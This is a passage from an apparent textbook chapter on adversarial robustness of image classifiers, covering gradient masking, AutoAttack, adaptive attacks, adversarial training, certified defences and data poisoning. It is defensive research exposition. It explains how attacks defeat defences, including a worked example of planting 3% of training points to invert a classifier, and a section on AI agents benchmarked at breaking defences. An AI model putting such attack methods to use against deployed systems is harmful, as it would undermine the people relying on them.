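One simple check for masking is to remove the limit on the attack. An attacker who can change every pixel to any value can replace the picture with one from another class, so accuracy should fall to zero. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks for reading ballots, one such unlimited attack left a network 16% accurate, so the attack was failing to find adversarial examples that certainly existed. It is also suspicious if a black-box attack does more damage than a white-box attack with the same limit, because the white-box attacker has strictly more information.

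Masking continued after 2018. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes later findings that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, can mask gradients at some settings. Defences that clean images with a diffusion model (a type of image generator) also collapsed once researchers calculated the gradients and sampled the randomness correctly.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein wanted a test that would not depend on a researcher's skill or patience in tuning the attack. Their AutoAttack is a fixed collection of four:

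- an automatic version of PGD with the cross-entropy loss, run for 100 steps;
- the same automatic PGD with a different loss, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes, with 100 steps for each;
- FAB (Fast Adaptive Boundary), a minimum-distance attack, also aimed at nine wrong classes;
- Square Attack, with 5,000 queries, which gradient masking does not affect because it uses no gradients.

Automatic PGD starts with steps of twice the perturbation limit, to explore widely. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the highest loss found has stopped increasing. It then resumes from the input with the highest loss so far.

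The alternative loss deals with the scaling problem. In its basic form, it is

−(correct class's score − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For the scores 6, 1 and 0, the loss is −5/6. Multiplying the scores by 40 gives −200/240, which is the same number, so enlarging the scores no longer hides the slope. The loss is positive only when the network gives a wrong answer.

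These changes matter even for networks whose defences aren't broken. On 43 networks with defences against L-infinity attacks, the most successful standard version of PGD, with the cross-entropy loss, left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. The automatic version with the new loss reduced it to 48.5%. Croce and Hein then ran the full collection of attacks on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. For 13 of them, robust accuracy was more than 10 percentage points below the published figure. Some of those papers had tried to follow published guidelines for testing defences.

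AutoAttack became the standard test of robustness, and RobustBench uses it for its leaderboard. But Croce and Hein offered it only as a minimum test, and later attacks have outperformed it. Talluri mentions one that did so on 16 of 20 defended networks.

Scionis and colleagues measured how close AutoAttack comes to the best result from a large pool of minimum-distance attacks, using 13 networks that played no part in designing their own collection of attacks. A score of 100% means matching the pool's best result over the whole curve. For L-infinity limits, AutoAttack scored above 98% on every network, and where their own collection scored higher, the difference was less than a percentage point. For L2 limits, AutoAttack's lowest score was 93.7%, compared with 98.4% for the new collection on the same network. AutoAttack thus seems to be close to the best known standard attacks for L-infinity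 limits, the most common type, but it may not be close to the true worst case, which neither collection can reveal.

Software errors can matter more than the choice of algorithm. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), Cinà, Pintor and colleagues compared 102 attacks, including implementations of the same attack, automatic PGD, from different software libraries. On CIFAR-10, it scored 90.9% on a similar scale in one library and 26% in another. They blame the gap on small details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

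### Adaptive attacks

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, with full knowledge of how that defence works. The techniques of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner were adaptive. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen more defences in 2020. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) summarizes the rule they drew from this: the attacker must know the defence and be free to change strategy in response.

The right attack depends on what the defence does. If the defence adds random noise to the scores it reveals, a black-box attacker can send the same image 100 times and average the scores, which cuts the typical noise to a tenth. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) proposes a defence that instead distorts the scores consistently, so averaging doesn't remove the error. The defence held up against averaging and one other adaptive attack. But these are only two of the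 many attacks someone could devise, and distorting the scores would not stop an attacker who had the network's parameters.

Adaptive attacks don't always succeed. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and rebuild each image before classifying it, to try to remove the attacker's changes. One older compression model showed typical gradient masking and was vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Two models that rebuild images more realistically lost only a little accuracy under the same attacks. This is better evidence of robustness than a result against PGD alone, but a failed search doesn't prove that no successful attack exists.

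### Testing the attack itself

When an attack fails, a tester would like to know whether it could have succeeded. In 2022, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, proposed a way to find out, which is to plant adversarial examples in a defended network and see whether the attack finds them. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

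1. Draw random points well inside the image's perturbation set, and others exactly on its edge.
2. Keep every layer of the network except the last, and train a new last layer to tell the inner points from the edge points without a single error.
3. Run the original attack on this modified network, starting from the original image.

The original image counts as an inner point, so every edge point is now an adversarial example. If the attack misses them all, it is too weak to show that the original network was robust. The researchers rescale the new layer's scores to match the original range, so that any masking caused by large scores remains. They also check how often the same number of random guesses would succeed, to make sure the task isn't trivial.

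Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of 13 defences, and 11 of the evaluations failed. Later attacks had already broken nine of those 11 defences, and the researchers broke the other two themselves. Stronger attacks that broke the defences passed the test. The researchers deliberately chose defences that mostly had known flaws, so the 85% failure rate can't be generalised to all published evaluations. But the test would have caught most of these mistakes before publication.

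Failing the test discredits the evaluation, but the defence might still be good. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a reliable evaluation, since planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones. Defences that reject suspicious inputs need an extra version of the test, because an attack could pass the basic version while ignoring the detector. The tester therefore also reverses the goal and checks whether the attack can find an input that the detector rejects.

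### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive attacks take expert labour, which is one reason many defences are never tested against a good one. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents (language models that can write and run code by themselves) could carry out such attacks.

The benchmark contains 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers. Of these, 24 come from a Google self-study course, where known defences were rewritten as clean, simple exercises. The other 51, from 46 papers, are the original research code or other people's versions of it. In the task Carlini and colleagues describe, the agent receives the defence's code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it may change them. It succeeds if its altered images reduce the network's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the originals. This threshold is fairly demanding, because an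 agent that cut a defence's accuracy from 90% to 50% would fail, even though that drop would disprove many published claims.

Several agents combined broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% of the exercises and 30% of the real defences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, did almost as well on the exercises, at 75%, but broke only 13% of the real defences. Success on tidy exercises therefore did not reliably predict success on research code.

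An earlier version of the paper shows where the agents got stuck. They had to work through four stages in order. Of the 51 real defences, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got the defended network running for 31, made it possible to calculate gradients for 22, tried FGSM on 13, and built a full iterative attack such as PGD for 11. Many failures came from ordinary programming problems. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that it doesn't have. The agents also never found the right fix when gradient masking was the obstacle.

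These agents date from the first half of 2025, and their successors are much more capable. In *Claudini* (2026), agents with access to earlier attack code devised new algorithms that outperformed more than 30 existing methods for attacking language models. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar jump in the ability to attack ordinary software. Neither result concerns image classifiers, but 37% is probably well below what agents could achieve on the same defences now. Researchers could reasonably run such an agent against any new defence before publishing it.

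### Attacks the defender did not foresee

All the tests so far assume that the tester knows the perturbation set, but a real attacker can use changes outside it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well defences work against kinds of change that their designers did not train them to resist.

Of the six attacks on photographs, one limits the L1 norm, which is the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The others warp the image, alter its JPEG-compressed form, or overlay fog, snow or a striped noise pattern. All six use gradients to choose their changes, so the fog, for example, is placed where it most harms the network's accuracy. Randomly generated fog and snow from the same programs had little effect.

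A change of a given size may be trivial for one kind of attack and devastating for another, so the researchers compare each network with specialists:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six strengths) / (sum of the specialists' accuracies at the same strengths)

The specialists are networks that had adversarial training against that very attack, and the best one at each strength sets the standard. A score of 50 means that the network's accuracies add up to half of theirs, not that it classifies half the images correctly. The overall score is the mean for the six attacks. These are some of the results on a set of photographs in 100 classes, with limits on the 0 to 255 brightness scale:

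| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L-infinity attack | Mean score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, limit 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| L-infinity, limit 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, limit 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Adversarial training with an L-infinity limit of 8 triples the mean score on unforeseen attacks, but the network scores only about half as high on them as on the attack it was trained against. Raising the limit to 32 improves the L-infinity score but lowers the mean score on unforeseen attacks. A tester who used only L-infinity attacks would therefore choose the wrong network for an attacker who uses fog or warping.

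The six attacks are unforeseen only as long as nobody trains against them, and they can't represent everything an attacker might invent. The score is also a mean, so it hides the worst case. If a network is 80% accurate under fog and 80% accurate under snow, an attacker who can choose between them for each image could reduce accuracy to 60% if the two attacks defeat different images. MultiRobustBench, a later benchmark that Talluri describes, ran nine attacks at 20 strengths on 16 networks and reported the worst case as well as the average. In the worst case, the networks did worse than random guessing.

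## Training and proof as defences, and what they cost

Adversarial training involves attacking a network throughout its training and training it to answer correctly under attack. It has held up better against strong attacks than any other defence, but it usually lowers accuracy on clean inputs and does not guarantee robustness. Certificates provide that guarantee, but so far only for smaller changes to the input or with a much greater loss of accuracy.

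### Adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that give a low adversarial risk, not just a low average loss:

min over θ of E [ max over x′ in S(x) of L(f(x′), y) ]

The only new part is the minimum, which stands for the developer's choice of parameters.

A model with two weights is enough to illustrate one training step. Suppose its score is 2 times the first input minus the second, and it gives the class "plus" a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). For the training example (1, 1), labelled "plus", the score is 1 and the loss is 0.31. An attacker who can change each input by 0.1 lowers the first and raises the second, giving (0.9, 1.1). This reduces the score to 0.7 and raises the loss to 0.40.

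The training step now adjusts the weights to lower the loss on (0.9, 1.1) instead of (1, 1). With a step size of 1, the weights go from 2 and −1 to 2.30 and −0.64. The worst permitted input is still (0.9, 1.1), but its score is now 1.37 and its loss 0.23.

For a deep network, training relies on PGD to find a bad input. Bartoldson and colleagues use a typical recipe for CIFAR-10:

1. Take a batch of one or two thousand training images and give each a random change of up to 8/255.
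2. Run ten PGD steps of 2/255 against the current network, cutting the total change back to 8/255 after each step.
3. Hold the altered images fixed, calculate how the loss on them depends on the parameters, and move the parameters a little way downhill.
4. Start again with the next batch. The network has changed, so old adversarial images may no longer fool it.

Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so a step of adversarial training takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

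Bartoldson and colleagues also use the TRADES loss, which adds two terms. The first is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second is a constant (here 5) times a measure of how far the network's probabilities move between the clean and the altered image. Raising the constant usually increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

Because PGD can miss the worst input, adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, stress that the method therefore can't guarantee any level of robustness, and that developers have to measure the result with attacks. The danger is greatest when training uses attacks that need little computation. For example, a network trained against single FGSM steps can learn to make that step fail but remain vulnerable to PGD.

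As the fog and warping attacks showed, adversarial training works best against the kind of change it uses. If the attacker's perturbation set lies inside the one used in training, the adversarial risk is no higher than the developer planned for. If the attacker's set is larger, the risk can be higher. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal prove in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* that this increase depends on how far the network's internal features can move under perturbations from the larger set. In their experiments, penalising such movement during training improved robustness to unforeseen attacks.

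Training on several kinds of attack at once has not solved the problem. *Position* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the best approach in one broad comparison was only 3.3% accurate against the attack that worked best on it. The paper instead favours planning to update a deployed model quickly when a new attack appears.

### More data, larger networks and more compute

Networks overfit more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. Rice, Wong and Kolter showed in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) that robust accuracy on test images peaks partway through training and then falls, even as the network keeps improving on its training images. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so adding more is an obvious remedy.

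RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard shows how much they help. In the table, a WideResNet-70-16 is a network 70 layers deep and 16 times the standard width. Robust accuracy is measured under changes of up to 8/255 to each pixel value.

| Network | Year | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 2018 | None | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
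| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | Real photographs | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 2021 | 100 million generated | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 2021 | 100 million generated | 87.5% | 63.4% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 100 million generated | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million generated | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The two networks from 2020 come from the same paper and have the same architecture. The one trained with additional photographs scored almost nine points higher in robust accuracy and nearly six points higher in clean accuracy. The three networks from 2021 all come from another paper, in which the larger networks did better with the same number of generated images.

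The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. The 2023 network used half as many as the largest 2021 network, but they came from a better diffusion model, and its robust accuracy was more than four points higher. The training methods also differed, so the images may not account for the whole gain. RobustBench doesn't count generated images as extra data, so the leading network is marked "no" in the "extra data" column despite its 300 million generated images.

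Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far this can go. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images each, and fitted a formula to the loss under attack. For perfectly realistic generated images, it is

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they estimated from the experiments. More parameters shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but neither affects E. With less realistic images, B and E are larger.

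The formula proved useful for planning because it implied that earlier networks were too large and had been trained on too few images. A network with 79 million parameters reached 71.6%, about a point more than the previous record holder, which had 267 million parameters and was trained with the same amount of computation.

The formula also predicts that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations. By the paper's estimate, 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024 would need about 3,000 years to do this. The largest training run in the study used a little over 10^21 operations, so the prediction extrapolates by a factor of nearly a billion, and the exact figure is unreliable. The prediction also assumes today's training methods, and a more efficient algorithm could reduce the computation needed. The slow growth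 in accuracy within the measured range is better established.

### Where results stand

In April 2026, Bartoldson and colleagues' network still led the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, whose newest entries dated from 2024. It correctly classified 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones. If we leave out the attacked images that people could no longer match to their labels, its accuracy under attack rises to about 79.5%, against an estimated 96.5% for people.

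Robust accuracy is much lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has tiny photographs in 100 classes, the best network in the *RobustBench* tables has 42.66% robust accuracy at the same limit of 8/255, and 75.22% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, which has full-size photographs in 1,000 classes, the best network has 59.68% robust accuracy, but at half that limit, and 78.62% clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 limit of 0.5, the best network has 84.97% robust accuracy and 95.54% clean accuracy.

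The second-place entry on the CIFAR-10 list, MeanSparse, shows why such tables need careful reading. It takes Bartoldson and colleagues' trained network and adds operations that suppress small variations in its internal features. The modified network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, apparently a new record. An adaptive attack that ran the added operations normally but ignored them when calculating gradients reduced the score to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

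Small improvements continue to appear. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that an add-on raised a small network's accuracy against an ensemble of attacks by about five points but modestly reduced its accuracy on clean inputs.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what an ordinary network would have scored. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 networks from RobustBench with that of several ordinary ("vanilla") baselines. The gaps below are averages, in percentage points.

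| Dataset and limit | Robust networks | Gap to best ordinary model | Gap to median ordinary model | Gap to same architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 7.7 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 29.5 | 24.3 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 17.9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

On ImageNet, the accuracy gap between adversarially trained and ordinary models is half as large when the baseline is the median ordinary model (82.6% accurate) instead of the best one (91.0%). Someone deciding which model to install should look at the gap to the best model, since that is the accuracy they give up. But much of that gap comes from better architectures and training data, so the gap to the median model, in the last column, is a fairer guide to the accuracy lost to adversarial training itself.

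Even that column is approximate, because Bunzel found no published figure for the exact architecture of about half the networks and used a related one. Restricting the comparison to exact matches cuts the CIFAR-100 gap from 17.5 to 14.0 points and raises the CIFAR-10 gap at 8/255 slightly, to 7.9. The ordinary networks also come from other projects, which used different training recipes. The *PRBench* experiment changed only the training method, and adversarial training lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 11 points.

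The averages include many old networks, and the best recent ones lose less accuracy on clean images. The current CIFAR-10 leader is 5.8 percentage points below the best ordinary model. It is only 1.1 points below the ordinary network that RobustBench lists for comparison, but that gap understates the loss, because the ordinary network is much smaller and was trained without generated images.

Bunzel uses AutoAttack scores throughout, so he names MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. A MeanSparse network also tops each of his other three lists, but adaptive attacks push all of them down to second or third place. On ImageNet, for example, robust accuracy falls from 62.12% to 58.92%. This doesn't affect the clean-accuracy gaps, which are the point of his study.

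### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that for some data no training method can avoid the trade-off. Their example extends the earlier Gaussian one, in which each input has 100 numbers with means of 0.2 or −0.2. It adds one more number, called the sturdy number here, which is always +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. The attacker can change each number by up to 0.4.

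The most accurate classifier on clean data combines all 101 numbers and is right 99.2% of the time, but only about 10% of the time under attack. A shift of 0.4 turns a mean of 0.2 into −0.2, so the 100 weak numbers together strongly favour the wrong class. A classifier that uses only the sign of the sturdy number is right 95% of the time with or without an attack, because a change of 0.4 can't make +1 negative.

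No classifier can maximise both clean and robust accuracy here. After the attack, the weak numbers of a "plus" input look exactly like those of an untouched "minus" input. A classifier that still answers "plus" must be relying on the sturdy number, so it will also answer "plus" for the 5% of untouched minus inputs whose sturdy number is wrong. Robust accuracy can therefore be at most 95/5 = 19 times the clean error, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can be at most 19% accurate under attack.

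The proof is sound for data of this kind, but it doesn't show that photographs are like that. People classify most attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly and are also accurate on clean ones, so at least most of the images contain enough evidence to classify them even after an attack.

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues offered a different explanation in *Understanding and mitigating the tradeoff between robustness and accuracy* (2020). They studied linear regression problems in which a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust solution exists, and showed that training on perturbed examples could still raise the error on clean ones when data was limited. Adding unlabelled data removed this increase in their setting. The RobustBench results fit this account, since additional photographs raised both clean and robust accuracy.

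In *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition* (2022), Pang, Lin and colleagues blamed the trade-off on how robustness is defined. Standard adversarial training requires the same output everywhere within the limit, even where the true class probabilities would change slightly, which makes the network too smooth. Bunzel accepts that better training has narrowed the gap but says it is still large, especially on CIFAR-100. More recent work, such as *Robust Alignment* (2026), tries to reconcile clean and robust accuracy within adversarial training.

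*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known account of why adversarial examples exist. It proposes that images contain patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice and small changes can reverse. These patterns correspond to the weak numbers in the example. Ordinary training uses any pattern that helps, including these.

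In their main experiment, they took training images, altered each one slightly until an ordinary network gave it a different label, and recorded that label as the correct one. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for example. A new network trained on it still classified normal, correctly labelled test images far better than chance, so the small alterations must have contained information that helps identify the classes in normal images.

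Preetum Nakkiran replied the same year that some adversarial examples are just bugs. He constructed examples that fool one network but don't transfer to others, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about normal images. So useful but fragile patterns explain some adversarial examples, including many that transfer between networks, but not all.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a newer, geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with a probability above 90%. They sampled this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the probability passed that threshold. In an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the samples for a class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, whereas natural photographs of a class vary in only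 10 to 20 by a similar measure. If the "cat" set spreads through nearly the whole space of images, every picture of a dog is close to an image that the network classifies as a cat.

Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets had higher robust accuracy, as the theory predicts. This is a correlation, though, and adversarial training could lower the dimension and raise robustness separately. The 90% threshold also means something different for robust networks, which typically give the right class a probability of only 60% to 70%.

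Their simplified model explains the direction of the effect better than its size. In the model, a random point lies about 7 units, in L2 distance, from a set that fills the space. Changing every colour value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image only 1.7 units.

### Interval bounds

A certificate is a proof that no change in the perturbation set alters the network's output on a given input. As Brau and colleagues note, a network can have a certificate for a wrong answer if it is confidently wrong about an image. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network both classifies correctly and has a certificate for. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound.

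The simplest proofs use interval bounds, which replace each input and each value the network computes with the range it could take. For example, suppose a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and receives the input (1, 1), and an attacker can change each input by up to 0.1. Both inputs then lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The output is lowest when the first input is low and the second is high, at 2 × 0.9 − 1.1 = 0.7, and highest in the opposite case, at 2 × 1.1 − 0.9 = 1.3. The output therefore lies in [0.7, 1.3] for every change the attacker is allowed to make.

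The next layer takes these ranges as its inputs, and so on to the last layer. If the lowest possible score of the correct class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the proof is complete. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

The weakness of interval bounds is that they compute each neuron's range separately, as if an attacker could choose different inputs for each neuron. Suppose a second neuron has weights 1.5 and −1, so its output on the same input lies in [0.25, 0.75]. If the two neurons' outputs are the scores of two classes, interval bounds allow the first class to score 0.7 while the second scores 0.75, and the proof fails. But the first class always wins, because its score exceeds the second's by half the first input, or at least 0.45.

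The error grows with depth. The first neuron turned a possible change of 0.1 into one of 0.3, and five layers that each tripled the range would turn it into 24.3. Interval bounds are therefore useless for most ordinary networks. Developers have to train networks to keep the ranges narrow, which they do by lowering the loss at the worst end of the range instead of the loss that PGD finds.

RobustBench lists one network of this kind, from *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2020). It is provably robust on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 test images at 8/255, and AutoAttack leaves it 32.64% accurate, so we know its true robust accuracy to within half a percentage point. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%, by far the largest drop among the CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench*. The leading adversarially trained network is more than twice as accurate under attack, but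 nobody has proved that this accuracy would hold against every attack of the same size.

### Exact verification and its limits

A complete verifier avoids the looseness of interval bounds by settling every case. Most networks use ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. If the bounds show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative, the verifier can treat the unit as a linear function. If the input could be either, the verifier may have to split the problem in two, and 50 such units can give about 10^15 combinations. Verifiers use bounds to discard most of these, but verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

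Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, used such verifiers to find the largest change to each input that provably leaves the network's answer the same. They searched for this limit by raising it when the verifier proved robustness and lowering it when the verifier found a counterexample. This worked well for small networks that read handwritten digits, and showed that the limit varied greatly between inputs. In 11 of 12 networks, the limits followed a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of unusually robust inputs.

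For CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, complete verification of the larger networks took too much computation to give dependable results. Adversarial training improved robustness but generally increased the computation needed for the proofs. Bosman and colleagues conclude that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters. They also describe certified training as computationally demanding and often unstable.

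Brau and colleagues favour networks that limit their own sensitivity by design. A network's Lipschitz constant is the most by which it can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 1, an input change of L2 size 0.5 can't move the list of class scores by more than 0.5. For L2 changes, the guaranteed radius is

radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × Lipschitz constant)

With scores of 3.0 and 1.6 and a constant of 1, the radius is 1.4/1.41, or about 0.99. One ordinary run of the network produces both scores, so the certificate adds almost no computation.

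The constant is hard to determine and keep small. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a safe upper bound, but ten layers that could each double a change give a bound of 1,024, even if the network never amplifies a change to a real input by nearly that much. The usual solution is to build every layer with a constant of at most 1. Training must then produce large gaps between the scores, because a known constant alone doesn't make a certificate large enough to be useful.

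### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for networks far too large for a verifier, because it never looks inside them. It classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and takes a majority vote. The certificate applies to the vote, not to the original network. If the winning class has a probability of p under noise with standard deviation σ, no change with an L2 norm below

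radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that has a share p of a bell curve below it. For p = 0.99 it is 2.33, so noise of 0.5 gives a radius of about 1.16. For p = 0.9 the radius is 0.64, and for p = 0.5 it is zero.

The formula comes from the classifier that would be easiest to attack. Among all classifiers that assign 99% of the noisy copies to the winning class, this one has a flat decision boundary 2.33 standard deviations of the noise from the input, which is a distance of 1.16. Moving the input that far puts it on the boundary, where the vote is tied. For any other classifier with the same vote, the move needed to tie it is at least as large.

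Nobody knows p exactly, so testers estimate it from a sample and use a cautious lower limit. The guarantee is therefore probabilistic, and certifying a large radius takes many samples. Suppose we accept a 0.1% risk that the certificate is wrong. With 1,000 noisy copies, noise of 0.5 can't certify a radius above 1.23, even if every copy gets the same label. With 100,000 copies, the ceiling rises to 1.90. A vehicle that has to classify many camera frames every second can't run its network 100,000 times for each frame.

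Noise of 0.5 is also half the full brightness range, enough to hide fine detail. The underlying network must learn to classify these noisy images, and it usually loses clean accuracy. Less noise preserves accuracy but shrinks the certified radius proportionally.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established the formula in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) and reached 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet at an L2 radius of 0.5. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues raised this to 71% in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) by removing the noise with a diffusion model before classification.

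Those figures are higher than the 59.68% that leads the ImageNet leaderboard, but they apply to a much weaker attacker. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 150,528 numbers. If an attacker spreads an L2 change of 0.5 evenly over them, each moves by about a third of 1/255, whereas the leaderboard allows 4/255. The L2 and per-number limits are closer on small CIFAR-10 images. An L2 radius of 1.74 would cover every change of up to 8/255 per number, but to reach that radius with noise of 0.5, the winning class must get about 99.98% of the vote.

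### Cleaning and detecting altered inputs

Some defences process the input before classification and leave the classifier unchanged. Purification is meant to remove the attacker's changes. In diffusion purification, the defender adds enough noise to mask those changes, uses a diffusion model to reconstruct a clean image, and classifies the result. Detection is meant to identify altered inputs and reject them.

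Detectors of adversarial examples have fared badly against adaptive attacks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner examined ten detectors and got past all of them, mostly by searching for images that fooled the classifier and were also classified as normal by the detector.

Diffusion purification lasted longer, because an attacker has to follow gradients through a long, random reconstruction. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026) cites an accuracy of 71.29% for DiffPure, the best-known version, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 under a form of AutoAttack adapted to random defences. Talluri describes how such defences later collapsed, so this figure is weak evidence of robustness against a capable attacker. Purification is also slow, because the diffusion model must run many times for each image.

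RobustBench avoids most of these disputes by accepting only defences that have usable gradients, involve no randomness and don't solve an optimisation problem for each input. This excludes defences that might score well only because the attack was too weak, but the leaderboard therefore can't show whether any of them work.

Habibi and colleagues' own network is such a case. Its units behave like coupled oscillators that synchronise with their neighbours, and it learns first by predicting one altered view of an image from another. Without adversarial examples in training or purification, it reached 76.63% accuracy under the same adapted AutoAttack. They add that its clean accuracy is lower than that of large adversarially trained networks and that the result isn't directly comparable with the leaderboard.

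They did check for gradient masking, using black-box attacks, transfer attacks and stronger versions of PGD. But the network starts its oscillators at random, and DiffPure's history shows that a random defence can score well in the same test that produced the 76.63%. An attack designed for the oscillators would be much better evidence, as would the same test on the version that starts from a fixed state.

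## Changes to the training data

In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training data, which can make the model fail even on unmodified test inputs. Spam filters are an obvious target because they learn partly from messages that spammers write.

To compare the two problems in symbols, let P be the distribution of clean data, A the learning algorithm, which takes data and returns a model, and R(f, Q) the expected loss of a model f on a distribution Q. The attacker's best results are

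test-time attack: max over Q near P of R(A(P), Q)

training-time attack: max over Q near P of R(A(Q), P)

In a test-time attack, the model A(P) is fixed and the attacker changes the test distribution. In a poisoning attack, the attacker changes the training distribution to Q, and the algorithm returns a different model, A(Q), which is still tested on P. Poisoning is harder to optimise because properly evaluating each candidate Q requires training a new model.

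Poisoning and test-time changes also differ in when the developer acts. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* that a developer facing test-time changes has to commit to a model first and hedge against every change that might follow. With poisoning, the developer acts after the data has been changed and can try to work out what the clean data looked like.

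"Near" also tends to mean something different. In a model that the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, the training data come from (1 − ε)P + εH, where P is the clean distribution and H is any distribution the attacker chooses. A stronger attacker sees the clean sample before replacing up to a share ε of it. In both cases, most points are clean, but the others can be anywhere.

### Planted points

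In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes, each input is a list of 100 numbers, with a mean of 0.2 in every position for the plus class and −0.2 for the minus class. Each class mean is at an L2 distance of √(100 × 0.2²) = 2 from the origin. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results. On clean data, this gives about 0.2 in every position. Using these averages as weights gives the summing classifier, which has an error of 2.3%.

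Now suppose an attacker replaces 3% of the training points with inputs labelled "plus" in which every number is −6.5. These points lie 65 units from the origin, on the minus side. Measured along the line through the two class means, the learner's average becomes

0.97 × 2 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.01

The weights have changed sign, so the classifier calls plus inputs "minus" and minus inputs "plus". It gets 97.7% of clean test inputs wrong.

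A distance of 65 units is barely enough. The average of a finite sample varies by chance, so a careful attacker would place the planted points further out. With 10,000 training points and the planted ones at 80 units, the error would be about 97.5%.

The attack depends on the planted points being far from the origin. Ordinary inputs in this problem lie about 10 units from it. If the developer removed every point more than 12 units away, planted points making up 3% of the data could raise the error only to about 2.5%, wherever the attacker put them.

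### Medians and filters

An attacker can move an average any distance by planting a single point far enough away. Statisticians measure this vulnerability with the breakdown point, the smallest share of the data that an attacker must control to make an estimate arbitrarily bad. It is 1/n for the average of n points and about one half for the median.

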